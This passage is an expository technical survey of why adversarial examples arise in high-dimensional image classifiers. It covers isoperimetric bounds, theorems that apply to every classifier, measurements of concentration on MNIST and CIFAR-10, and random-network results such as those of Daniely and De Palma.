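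The velocity along this arc is v(α) = −x sin α + y cos α. At each α, the position u and the velocity v are independent Gaussian vectors. The score changes at the rate ∇f(u)·v. Given u, this rate is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation ‖∇f(u)‖ ≤ 1, even though v has length about √d. Its average absolute value is therefore at most √(2/π). Over an arc of length π/2 in α, the average difference between f(x) and f(y) is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25. The scores of random inputs stay close together for the same reason that random noise has little effect on a linear classifier, which is that a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

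If both signs are common, the scores must also be close to zero. Suppose f is negative on at least 1% of the inputs. Then the median is at most 2.33L, since a higher median would leave fewer than 1% of the scores below zero, and so 99% of the scores are below 4.65L. A step as long as the input could change the score by up to L√d, which is 388L for d = 150,528. Nearly all positive scores are therefore at most about 1.2% of that maximum change, and the same holds for the size of negative scores if f is positive on at least 1% of the inputs.

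An input with a small score can still be far from the boundary. If the score at x is 4L but the gradient around x has norm L/100, the first-order distance to the boundary is 400, which is more than the norm of the input. The statement about sets rules this out for most inputs. So does the statement about functions, when applied to the distance from the other class instead of the score.

### Small classes and uneven distributions

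The guaranteed distance grows slowly as a class shrinks, because smaller sets grow proportionally faster when extended outwards. In a form of the Gaussian inequality that Latała gives, a set of small probability p extended in all directions gains probability at a rate of at least about p√(2 log(1/p)) per unit of distance, where log is the natural logarithm. For a class containing one input in a million, adding the points within a distance of 0.1 raises the probability by more than 60%.

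Half of all inputs therefore lie within about √(2 log(1/p)) of the class, and 99% lie within at most 2.33 more. The perturbation vanishes relative to ‖x‖ = √d as long as log(1/p) grows more slowly than d. This holds even for a class whose share shrinks like 1/d¹⁰.

If a class's share p shrinks exponentially with d, the distance to the decision boundary does not vanish relative to the input's length. For example, if p = e^(−d/8), the distance is about √d/2, half the input's length. This p is about 10^(−43) for d = 784 and about 10^(−8172) for d = 150,528.

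Classes this small are easy to describe. Suppose every pixel is an independent standard normal number, and one class contains the images whose average pixel value is above 0.5. A photograph half a standard deviation brighter than usual is ordinary. But the average of 784 independent pixels has a standard deviation of 1/28, so 0.5 is 14 standard deviations above the mean, and the class has a probability below 10^(−44). To move a typical input into this class, we must brighten every pixel by about 0.5, a change half as long as the input. Theorems about arbitrary classifiers therefore need an assumption about how the data spread over the space.

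The number of pixels can also overstate the effective dimension. Prescott and colleagues extended the Gaussian inequality to distributions whose variance differs by direction. In the ℓ2 norm, the extended inequality multiplies the guaranteed distances by the largest standard deviation in any direction, and the extreme case is a half-space perpendicular to that direction. The typical length of an input, however, depends on the total variance. If the direction with the most variance carries 1% of the total, its standard deviation is a tenth of the typical length, and the distance for the 1% class is about 47% of ‖x‖, however many pixels the image has.

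The argument is also of little use for the ℓ∞ norm. For independent standard normal coordinates, Prescott and colleagues showed that the bound has the same form in that norm, and that a half-space perpendicular to one coordinate axis attains it. Moving into such a half-space means changing that coordinate by the full distance, up to 4.65 in the example, when a typical coordinate is only of order one.

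### The missing direction

The distance guaranteed by the isoperimetric inequality depends only on the class's probability. Rotating the class about the origin leaves that probability unchanged but changes the direction of the shortest path into the class, so the bound cannot determine that direction. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018), which applies Lévy's inequality to classifiers, accordingly presents its result as an existence result.

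A step in a random direction is extremely unlikely to cross the boundary. Suppose x lies 2.33 from a half-space and we take a step of twice that length. The step reaches the half-space only if its direction is within 60 degrees of the shortest path there. For d = 784, a bound on the size of spherical caps from Aubrun and colleagues implies that a random direction meets this condition with probability less than 10^(−49).

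The weights of a linear classifier give the direction to the nearest error, but Ford and colleagues had to search for that direction in a trained network. They used projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the total change within a set limit. They could report only the nearest error they found, because computing the exact distance is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every such problem in a reasonable time.

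## Theorems about every classifier and the data they leave out

In 2018, four groups of researchers used isoperimetric inequalities to prove theorems about any classifier. Each theorem guarantees that most inputs are close to one that the classifier labels differently or gets wrong. The theorems assume very little about the classifier, so their strength comes from their assumptions about the data. Their definitions of an adversarial example differ, and the definition determines whether a theorem applies to a perfect classifier.

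### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses a task with a known perfect solution. Each input is equally likely to lie on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3, both centred at the origin in 500 dimensions, and the classifier must tell which. Comparing ‖x‖ with 1.15 always gives the right answer, and every input is 0.15 from that decision boundary.

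They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then looked for mistakes with projected gradient descent, rescaling the input after every step so it stayed on its sphere and kept its true label. From random starting points on the inner sphere, the search found a misclassified point at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

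The theorem that explains this uses the error-region definition, in which an adversarial example is a nearby input that the classifier gets wrong. If a classifier mislabels a share p of the inner sphere, with p at most one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake is at most of order

Φ⁻¹(1 − p)/√d.

By Lévy's inequality, the mistakes are farthest away on average when they form a spherical cap. For d = 500, the formula gives about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.23 for one in ten million. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 therefore only slightly more than doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three architectures, and all of them stayed close to this limit as long as their error rates were large enough to measure.

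The limit disappears if the error rate is exactly zero. One of the three architectures squares the values in its hidden layer, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, a₁z₁² + … + a₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network makes no errors exactly when every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. It reached such a solution when it had an unlimited supply of training points. With a million, more than half of the coefficients ended up outside the range, yet it again made no mistakes on 20 million test points. The effects of the wrong coefficients average out at a random point, but an attacker can move the input towards a single axis whose coefficient is out of range.

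*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to solve the task almost perfectly, even under attack and with a modest number of training points. The method uses distances between points to infer the radius, since two random points on a sphere of radius r are nearly always about r√2 apart.

### Images from a smooth generator

Photographs don't lie on spheres, but a generative network can produce realistic images from Gaussian noise. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that every image has the form g(z), where z is a list of k independent standard normal numbers and g is the generator. It also assumes that g is smooth, which in the simplest version means that moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt, for some constant L.

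Any classifier of the images also divides the space of noise vectors z into regions, one per label. If no label covers more than half of that space, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality puts most noise vectors close to a region with a different label. The generator turns the short step between them into a small change to the image. The share of images with an adversarial example within distance η is therefore at least

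1 − √(π/2)·e^(−η²/(2L²)),

which is 83% for η = 2L. If we scale the images so that their average length matches that of z, about √k, this perturbation has relative size 2L/√k. It vanishes if k grows and L grows more slowly than √k. The number of pixels does not appear in the bound.

The theorem uses the prediction-change definition, so it covers even perfect classifiers and would apply to human vision too. Fawzi and colleagues therefore also infer that if people do withstand all small perturbations, a smooth generator with high-dimensional noise cannot describe natural images.

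The nearby image in the theorem is one that the generator can produce. Arbitrary changes to the pixels might flip the label much sooner, but modifying the classifier limits the difference. The modified classifier first replaces each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce, then classifies that image. If an attacker moves a generated image by r, the replacement is at most r from the altered image and so at most 2r from the generated image the attacker started with. So if the original classifier withstands all changes up to a given size that lead to another generated image, the modified classifier withstands arbitrary changes up to half that size.

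For actual image generators, the bound was much larger than the perturbations an attack needed. With k = 100 and a generator trained on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, the bound guaranteed that a quarter of the images had an adversarial example within 36% of the typical image length. An attack on three trained networks needed 0.4% to 1.4% for the same share. On CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the bound was 10%, while the attack needed 0.02% on two standard networks and 0.2% on one trained to resist attacks.

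Most of the gap between the bound and the measured robustness seems to come from the smoothness constant L. Measuring the perturbation in the noise vector instead of the image removes L from the calculation. On SVHN, the bound was then 1.6%, and the networks failed at about 0.6%.

### Pixels between 0 and 1

Shafahi and colleagues limited the density of the data directly instead of using a generator. Their images lie in the unit cube, where each of the d pixel values is between 0 and 1 and the total volume is 1. U is the highest density that a class reaches. A class spread evenly over the cube has U = 1, while a class packed into a small volume has a large U.

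Consider a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. The other labels cover at least half, so the points more than ε away from them have a total volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε). A random image from the class lands among these safe points with probability at most U times that volume. So with probability at least

1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε),

the classifier either mislabels the image or gives some point within ε of it a label other than the image's own class. This is the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the new label with the true label of the original.

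(Shafahi and colleagues print the exponent as −2πε², but this appears to be a slip. Their isoperimetric inequality for the cube says that the ε-neighbourhood of any set of volume ½ has volume at least Φ(√(2π)·ε), which gives −πε². The stronger version is false in high dimension. Half of the cube, cut off by the central hyperplane perpendicular to (1, …, 1), already violates it at ε = 2.)

For U = 1, more than 99% of the class lies within a distance of 1 of another label. A random point in the cube for 224 × 224 colour images has a length of about 224, so a distance of 1 is a relative perturbation of 0.45%. A moderately large U makes little difference. With U equal to a million, 99% of the class lies within 2.24 of another label.

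But U can easily grow exponentially with d. If the images of a class are spread evenly over a smaller cube, with every pixel between 0.25 and 0.75, then U = 2^d, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 0.47√d. That is nearly the images' own length, about 0.52√d, so halving the range of each pixel is enough to make the guarantee useless. Real images are much more restricted than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

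Shafahi and colleagues used enlarged MNIST digits to separate the effect of dimension from that of density. They replaced each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels and proved that the unavoidable perturbation becomes b times as long. A classifier of the large images can average each block and then apply a classifier of the small images, and the averaging shrinks any perturbation by at least a factor of b. Conversely, a perturbation of a small image becomes b times as long when each pixel turns into a block. The images also become b times as long, so the relative perturbation does not change, much as Tanay and Griffin had found with a linear classifier. U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the larger d.

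Classifiers with ordinary training didn't show this invariance, and those for the larger digits were much easier to fool. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples matched the theorem, with each doubling of the resolution doubling the perturbation they could withstand. The extra weakness of the ordinary classifiers therefore came from their training, not from a limit set by the data.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 × 56 digits, which have 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to a lower U for the more varied photographs, which is plausible, but they did not measure U for either dataset.

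### Any concentrated space

Mahloujifar and colleagues apply their two-stage expansion to the error region E, the set of inputs the classifier mislabels. Let p be the probability of E, and let α(b) = 1 − h(½, b) be the largest share of the space that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half the space.

If p > α(b₁), then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of the error set E. Suppose instead that at least half of them are farther than b₁ from E. Then the points within b₁ of those inputs have probability at least 1 − α(b₁), which exceeds 1 − p, so some of them must be in E. This contradicts the assumption that those inputs are all farther than b₁ from E. Since the b₁-neighbourhood of E covers more than half of the space, expanding it by a further b₂ covers all but at most α(b₂).

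If we measure distance by the number of coordinates changed, the theorem applies to many kinds of data, including inputs with independent coordinates of any distribution. An inequality of Talagrand's implies that if a classifier errs on 1% of inputs with 150,528 independent coordinates, we can make it err on at least 99% of them by changing at most 1,178 coordinates (0.8%) of each.

The theorem uses the error-region definition, so it doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no mistakes. For any other classifier, the standard families of concentrated spaces behave like Gaussian space, in that the required perturbation vanishes relative to typical distances unless the error rate falls exponentially with the dimension.

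### Two Gaussian classes

If the data distribution is concentrated, no wide gap can separate two sets that each hold a non-negligible share of the data. Real classes may well have such a gap between them, and a model with two Gaussian classes illustrates this case.

Suppose two equally common classes have inputs μ + z and −μ + z, where z is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. The best classifier takes the sign of μ·x. Its accuracy is Φ(‖μ‖), and the average distance from an input to the boundary, counting mistakes as negative, is ‖μ‖.

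If ‖μ‖ = 3 in every dimension, the accuracy is 99.9%. The typical distance to the boundary is 3, but the inputs have length about √d, so the relative distance is about 3/√d, which is 11% for d = 784 and 0.77% for d = 150,528. No other classifier can do better against an attacker who shifts every input by 3 towards the opposite class, because this shift makes the two classes identical and any classifier is then right only half of the time.

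Now let ‖μ‖ grow in proportion to √d, say ‖μ‖ = 0.1√d. Each pixel alone is weak evidence of the class, because its mean differs between the classes by only a fifth of a standard deviation. But the pixels are independent, so their evidence adds up. The relative distance to the boundary is about 0.1/√(1 + 0.01), or 10%, for every d. For d = 150,528, ‖μ‖ is 38.8, and an attacker who can move each input by half that distance succeeds on fewer than one input in 10⁸⁰.

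This robust classifier is consistent with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Each class alone is concentrated, but the classifier's error region within it has exponentially small probability, so the inequality guarantees mistakes only at a distance of ‖μ‖. The two classes together are not concentrated, because each contains half of the probability and its neighbourhood must extend about 2‖μ‖ to cover most of the other.

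### Localized classes

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) asks what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. The paper scales all inputs into a ball of radius 1 and calls a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if, with probability at least 1 − δ over inputs, it gives the input's correct label to the input and to every point within ε of it. This is again the corrupted-instance definition.

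A class is localized if some set S contains at least 1 − δ of its probability but has volume at most C·e^(−εd), where C is a constant. Pal and colleagues proved that if an (ε, δ)-robust classifier exists, at least one class must be localized. If there are K equally common classes, every class must be localized, with Kδ in place of δ.

The proof looks at the region A where the classifier gives a particular label. Let A′ be the part of A that is more than ε from its edge. An input of that class is safe only if it lies in A′, so nearly all of the class must be there. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality then shows how small A′ is:

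vol(A′) ≤ (1 − ε)^d·vol(A) ≤ e^(−εd)·vol(A).

For ε = 0.01, A′ takes up at most 0.04% of A's volume when d = 784, and less than 10^(−650) of it when d = 150,528. Nearly all of a high-dimensional region's volume is close to its boundary, so a classifier can be robust only if nearly all of each region contains no data.

This condition on the data is weaker than it may seem. The theorem also assumes that no perturbation of length ε can push an input out of the unit ball, so all the data must lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, which already has at most e^(−εd) of the unit ball's volume. Under the theorem, the data are also confined to a tiny part of the region with their own label.

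Localization isn't sufficient either, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Each class k must have a set S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of its probability may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then there is an (ε, δ + γ)-robust classifier that gives label k to every point within ε of S_k, except where these neighbourhoods overlap. The separation must be 2ε because each neighbourhood extends ε beyond its set and the attacker can move a point another ε. The proof uses the separation but not the sets' volumes, and it does not show how to learn the sets from examples.

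Their main example is on the unit sphere. One class lies in a cap around a point P, with its distance from P uniform between 0 and 0.1, and the other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class is infinite at P, so the sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, which has the same form as their cube theorem, does not apply. A hyperplane through the edge of the cap separates the classes. A perturbation of 0.01 can move only the outer tenth of the first class across this boundary and, in high dimension, almost none of the second.

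Pal and colleagues call localized distributions "concentrated", which is confusing because the word means nearly the opposite in "concentration of measure". A uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere has strong concentration of measure but is not localized, because its probability is spread evenly. A distribution can also have both properties, as a single tight Gaussian cluster does. The 2018 theorems leave out only distributions whose classes are far apart relative to their spread.

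Pal and colleagues infer from the robustness of human vision that natural image classes might be localized, and measurements from 2026 support this. Localization alone does not establish that the classes are also far enough apart.

### Measuring concentration on real images

Nobody can search all sets of images for the one with the smallest neighbourhood, but any set found shows that an error region of the same size could have a neighbourhood that small. A better search can therefore only weaken the case that concentration explains why small perturbations cause errors.

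Gilmer and colleagues tried this on MNIST with a half-space along the direction in which the digits vary most. The half-space contained 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to it was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance from an image to the nearest mistake was only 1.3.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general method. A search over arbitrary sets would overfit the sample, so they restricted it to simple shapes and proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of shapes and the number of images grow together at suitable rates. For the ℓ∞ norm, they covered dense clusters of images with boxes and took everything outside the boxes as the error region. For the ℓ2 norm, they built the region from balls. They then compared the results with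 the best robust classifiers of the time:

| Dataset and perturbation limit | Share of images in the region found | Share within the limit of it | Error rate of a robust classifier | Its error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

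On MNIST in the ℓ∞ norm, the classifier came close to the estimated limit. In the other two cases it fell far short, so concentration could not explain all of its failures.

In 2021, Prescott and colleagues repeated the search with half-spaces, which are the best possible sets for Gaussian data. A half-space has few parameters, so the method needed about a tenth as many images to converge. For CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 and an error region holding 5% of the images, the half-spaces left more than 93% of the images out of reach, compared with about 82% for the boxes. Concentration therefore makes failure under attack unavoidable on less than 7% of images for a classifier with a 5% error rate.

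Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial examples on the datasets they tested. That seems right for these perturbation sizes, but their result doesn't provide a robust classifier. Such a classifier would have to make mistakes only in something like the half-space they found, and training may not be able to find one. The rest of the gap must then come from the classifiers themselves, from the way training selects them, or from some obstacle in the data other than concentration.

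## Random functions: a fixed input and a randomly drawn classifier

Theorems that hold for every classifier require data that are spread over the space, and real images may not be. Results about random functions avoid this assumption by fixing one non-zero input x, which can be a photograph or pure static, and drawing the classifier at random.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, stress that such results also cover tasks for which a robust classifier exists. For example, a linear classifier robustly separates the two Gaussian classes with means 0.2√d apart, but a random network has adversarial examples near most inputs from these classes.

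### Random networks and their Gaussian limit

The simplest random network has one hidden layer. Bubeck and colleagues define it as

f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x))/√k,

where k is the number of hidden neurons and ψ is the activation. The weight vectors have independent normal entries with variance 1/d, and each aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If ‖x‖ = √d, every wᵢ·x is a standard normal number, and f(x) is a sum of k independent terms with mean zero. By the central limit theorem, the score is close to normal for large k. Its variance is the average of ψ(X)² over a standard normal X, which is ½ for ReLU.

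As k grows, the scores at any finite list of inputs also approach a joint normal distribution. A random function whose scores at every such list are exactly jointly normal is called a Gaussian process. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes Neal's 1996 proof of this limit for one hidden layer and extends the result to deep networks. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (2021) proves it for fully connected networks without requiring normally distributed weights, with the depth and input dimension fixed as the hidden layers widen.

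A Gaussian process with mean zero is determined by its covariance, the average of f(x)f(y) over all draws. Take a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and two inputs of length √d, and let t be the cosine of the angle between them. Their scores have correlation

κ(t) = (√(1 − t²) + t(π − arccos t))/π.

For perpendicular inputs this is 0.32, not zero, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so have something in common at every input.

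The formula implies that the scores of two inputs a short distance s apart differ by only about s/√(2d). So a short step chosen before we draw the network hardly changes the score, as with a linear classifier. To flip the sign with such a short step, we have to choose it after drawing the network.

### Rotating the network

Daniely uses the symmetry of the first layer to prove that such a step exists. The argument is easiest to follow when that layer is fully connected, so that f(x) = g(Wx), where W is the layer's weight matrix and g is everything after it. The proof requires W to be independent of g, and WU to have the same distribution as W for every rotation U. Matrices with independent normal entries of equal variance and random orthogonal matrices, both standard choices of initial weights, meet the second condition. Since f(U⁻¹x) = g(WU⁻¹x), the rotated network x ↦ f(U⁻¹x) has the same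 distribution as f.

We can therefore draw the network by first drawing f and then applying a uniformly random rotation U ∈ SO(d) of d-dimensional space. The rotated network's score at x is f(U⁻¹x), which is the score of f at a uniformly random point on the sphere of radius ‖x‖. The rotation doesn't change the network's distribution, but it lets us treat the fixed input as random and apply concentration of measure.

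Next, suppose f is balanced, in the sense that each sign takes up at least a share p of that sphere. If the activations are odd, meaning ψ(−t) = −ψ(t), as for tanh, and the neurons have no biases, then f(−x) = −f(x). So f has opposite signs at opposite points of the sphere, and p = ½.

We still need to show that a set with share p has a large neighbourhood. We define the distance between two rotations as the square root of the sum of squared differences between their matrix entries. If the values of a function on SO(d) never differ by more than the distance between its inputs, then by a standard concentration inequality, the probability that the function falls η or more below its average is at most e^(−(d−2)η²/8).

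Let A be a set of rotations with share at least p. Define h(U) as ε minus the distance from U to A, or zero where that would be negative. On A the function equals ε, so its average is at least pε. Outside the ε-neighbourhood of A it is zero, which is at least pε below the average. Hence

μ(A_ε) ≥ 1 − e^(−(d−2)ε²p²/8).

Two rotations at distance ε send x to points at most ε‖x‖ apart, so the inequality also holds on the sphere, with distances multiplied by ‖x‖. Applying it to the set of points classified as positive and to the set classified as negative shows that all but a fraction 2e^(−(d−2)ε²p²/8) of the sphere lies within ε‖x‖ of both sets.

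The random point U⁻¹x almost always falls in this large region. When it does, some point y within ε‖x‖ of it has the opposite sign under f. Rotation preserves distance, so Uy is as close to x as y is to U⁻¹x. The rotated network gives Uy the score f(y) and x the score f(U⁻¹x), which have opposite signs, so Uy is an adversarial example for x.

For odd activations and even d, setting ε = τ/√(d − 2) gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), either f(x) = 0 or an adversarial example exists within

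τ‖x‖/√(d − 2).

A probability of 99% requires τ = 13.0, which is a relative perturbation of 3.4% for d = 150,528 and 47% for d = 784. Most of the size of these perturbations comes from loose constants. For a fully connected first layer, applying Lévy's inequality on the sphere directly bounds the chance that no point of the other sign lies within s‖x‖/√d of x by e^(−s²/2). A probability of 99% then requires only s = 3.03, which lowers the relative perturbation to 0.78% for d = 150,528 and 11% for d = 784.

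The layers after the first do not have to be random. They can have any width, depth and weights, even weights chosen by hand, as long as the activations are odd and W is drawn independently of these layers.

Like other isoperimetric arguments, the proof shows that y exists but not how to find it. For many random networks, a single gradient step reaches such a point, but proving this requires a different argument.

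### Images cut into patches

Working with the rotation group is useful for convolutional networks, whose first layer applies the same weights at every position. Suppose the input has n positions with c numbers at each, so that d = nc. Rotating the weights is then equivalent to applying the same c-dimensional rotation to the vector at every position. The inputs reached this way fill only a small part of the sphere, so Lévy's inequality no longer applies, but the inequality on SO(c) does.

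The position vectors form the columns of a c × n matrix x, whose spectral norm ‖x‖_sp is the greatest factor by which x stretches any vector. If two rotations are ε apart, they send the input to points at most ε‖x‖_sp apart, so the distance in the theorem becomes τ‖x‖_sp/√(c − 2).

The spectral norm equals ‖x‖ if all the positions hold multiples of one vector, and it can be as small as ‖x‖/√min(c, n). For random inputs, it is close to this minimum. When there are no more positions than numbers per position, the perturbation for a random input is of order ‖x‖/√(nc), which is again ‖x‖/√d.

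For example, a first layer might cut a 224 × 224 colour image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, with 768 numbers in each. For an arbitrary image, the theorem gives a relative perturbation of 3.6% times τ. For random pixel values, the spectral norm is about √768 + √196, or 42, by a bound for Gaussian matrices that Daniely and Schacham quote. The image vector has length 388, so the relative perturbation is 0.39% times τ. The patches of a photograph resemble one another, which moves its bound towards the weaker 3.6% times τ. With τ = 13 that is 47%, so at this size the theorem mainly shows how the distance scales.

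A layer that slides a small filter over individual pixels has only three numbers per position, one per colour, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful for it.

### Balance

Everything in the proof except balance follows from the symmetry of the first layer, and symmetry alone is not enough. Let w be a uniformly random unit vector and take

f(x) = w·x + √d/2.

The function f(x) = w·x + √d/2, where w is a uniformly random unit vector, has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, and its random part, w·x, has the same distribution after any rotation. But on the sphere of radius √d, f is negative only where the cosine between x and w is below −½. For d = 784, that region makes up less than 10^(−49) of the sphere. At a typical x, w·x is of order one, so the decision boundary is about √d/2 away, which is half the length of the input.

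Daniely's general theorem therefore uses two parameters, p and q, to describe balance. It applies to random networks with a fully connected first layer. If, with probability q, such a network takes each sign on at least a share p of the rotated inputs, then it has an adversarial example within distance ε‖x‖ of the input x with probability at least q(1 − 2e^(−(d−2)ε²p²/8)).

ReLU is not an odd function, so the balance between signs needs a proof. Daniely takes m random points from the rotated inputs, where m is about √(log d). These points are nearly perpendicular at first. Each ReLU layer makes them more alike, but after a fixed number of layers their hidden representations are still a constant distance apart. Given those representations, the last layer's random weights make the m scores jointly normal. By Sudakov's inequality, the expected maximum of these scores grows like √(log m), while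 the variance of the maximum stays bounded. The largest score is therefore positive with high probability, and by symmetry the smallest is negative. If either sign had a share below 1/m², a sample of m points would usually miss it, so each sign must have a share of at least about 1/log d.

This argument guarantees a small relative perturbation only when d is very large. At d = 150,528, m is 3 and 1/log d is 8%. Putting p = 8% into the theorem gives a relative perturbation of 20% for 99% of balanced networks. For a fully connected first layer, the sharp inequality on the sphere would reduce this to about 1%.

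Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, studied how evenly untrained networks split inputs between classes. With centred random inputs and very wide layers, networks with odd activations split the inputs evenly, but ReLU networks do not. The fraction of inputs that a ReLU network classifies as positive varies from one random draw of the network to the next, however many inputs we test.

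The correlation between scores explains the variation. Random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so their scores all have the same correlation ρ, which we get by applying κ to 0 once per hidden layer. Each score is then the sum of a part common to all inputs, with a fraction ρ of the variance, and a part of its own. Francazi and colleagues measure the bias by the ratio of these variances, γ = ρ/(1 − ρ). The share of positive inputs is Φ(√γ·Z), where Z is a standard normal number that depends only on the weights. From this we can calculate how often one class almost disappears:

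| Hidden ReLU layers | Correlation ρ | Share of networks that give one class under 1% of random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.07% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 37% |

A class that covers 1% of the sphere is still within a distance of about 4.65 of nearly all inputs, so moderate depth barely weakens the conclusion. But if the depth grows without limit, ρ tends to 1 and the network assigns all inputs to one class.

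Balance on the sphere also doesn't guarantee balance on a dataset. Francazi and colleagues show that shifting the inputs away from zero, as happens when pixel values run from 0 to 1, can make an untrained ReLU network put nearly every image in one class. Such a network may still satisfy Daniely's condition, because that condition concerns copies of an image rotated in pixel space, almost all of which look like static.

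### A lower bound on the distance

Daniely's theorem shows that the distance to the boundary is at most of order ‖x‖/√d. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) proves that, with high probability, the distance is also at least of this order, up to logarithmic factors. This lower bound holds in the Gaussian-process limit, for ReLU networks with any combination of fully connected and convolutional layers, skip connections and pooling.

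The proof fixes the score at x and bounds the largest random fluctuation of the score within a given radius. When the radius is small, this fluctuation is small, so the boundary can lie within that radius only if |f(x)| is also small. A normal variable falls in a narrow interval around zero with probability proportional to the interval's width, so the bound on the share of networks whose boundary lies within a given distance grows in proportion to that distance.

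For a matching upper bound, De Palma and colleagues cite the 2018 theorems, which cover every classifier but assume random inputs. For a fixed input and a random network, the upper bound needs an argument like Daniely's, together with balance.

As with Daniely's theorem, the constants are weak. For d = 150,528 and 90% confidence, the guaranteed ℓ2 distance is only about 0.0005 for an input of norm 388. If the network average-pools all 224 × 224 positions into one before its final layers, the guaranteed distance shrinks by a factor of 224.

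Without pooling, moving the input by 6% of its length in a direction chosen in advance crosses no decision boundary with probability at least 90%. This distance is about 35 times the median relative perturbation that flips the sign of a random linear classifier of this size.

De Palma and colleagues then attacked random networks of several architectures, using 200 networks and ten random images per network at each input dimension d. They ran several attacks and kept the closest adversarial example. Above about 100 dimensions, the median ℓ2 distance stayed roughly constant as d grew, the ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes) grew like √d, and the ℓ∞ distance shrank like 1/√d. The relative perturbation fell like 1/√d in all three norms. An attack can only overestimate the distance to the boundary, so these measurements support the upper bound more directly than the lower one.

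They also trained one of the architectures, a small residual network, on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training hardly changed the median distance for MNIST digits but reduced it by a factor of about three for CIFAR-10 photographs. The random model therefore gave about the right distance for these small networks, though it overestimated their robustness on CIFAR-10.

### A classifier without a task

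Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) object in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that trained networks are not random, so what holds for random networks may not hold for them. A random network labels photographs no better than chance. Networks that label them well are an extremely small minority, so a property proved for most networks could fail for all the accurate ones.

The guarantee weakens as the network is required to fit more training labels. Suppose a random network matches m labels with probability 2^(−m), the same as guessing each by coin toss. With odd activations and a fully connected first layer, at most a share e^(−s²/2) of all networks have no adversarial example within s‖x‖/√d of x. Among the networks that match the labels, this share could be up to 2^m times as large, so the guarantee holds only if s is more than about 1.2√m. For d = 150,528 and 99%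 confidence, an adversarial example is guaranteed within a relative perturbation of 3.1% with 100 labels and 30% with 10,000. This applies only to a network drawn at random from those that fit the labels, and gradient descent does not pick networks that way.

De Palma and colleagues avoid the loss by making a stronger assumption, that the correct labels come from a random network of the same kind. If we then draw a network at random from those consistent with the training labels, and average over the possible labels, it has exactly the distribution of an untrained network, and so the same distribution of distances to the boundary. But the assumption also implies that tiny perturbations would change the true class of an ordinary photograph, which is hard to believe.

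Daniely and Schacham defend the random-network approach by arguing that adversarial examples are puzzling because humans do the same task without suffering from them. A theorem that applies to every classifier also applies to human vision, so it cannot explain this difference, but an explanation based on the network could.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, accept that such theorems apply to people. They imagine a person who labels images on a screen but leaves at least half of all possible images unlabelled because they look like static. For 224 × 224 colour images, their theorem implies that fewer than 1% of the labelled images would stay labelled under every change to about 630 of their 150,528 values. The theorem counts all possible images equally. Nearly all the labelled ones must then be borderline cases close to static, and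 photographs are such a negligible fraction of them that the result reveals little about how robustly the person labels photographs.

People's robustness to altered photographs seems to depend on the size of the perturbation. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine categories. Perturbations designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect, but perturbations of ℓ2 length 30 designed with a network trained on adversarial examples changed about 90% of the answers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 with a root-mean-square of 0.5, the image has a length of 194, so the relative perturbation is about 15%, some ninety times the 0.17% that flips the median random linear classifier. People are therefore not robust to every modest change, but these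 results don't suggest that perturbations as small as those in the theorems would change their answers.

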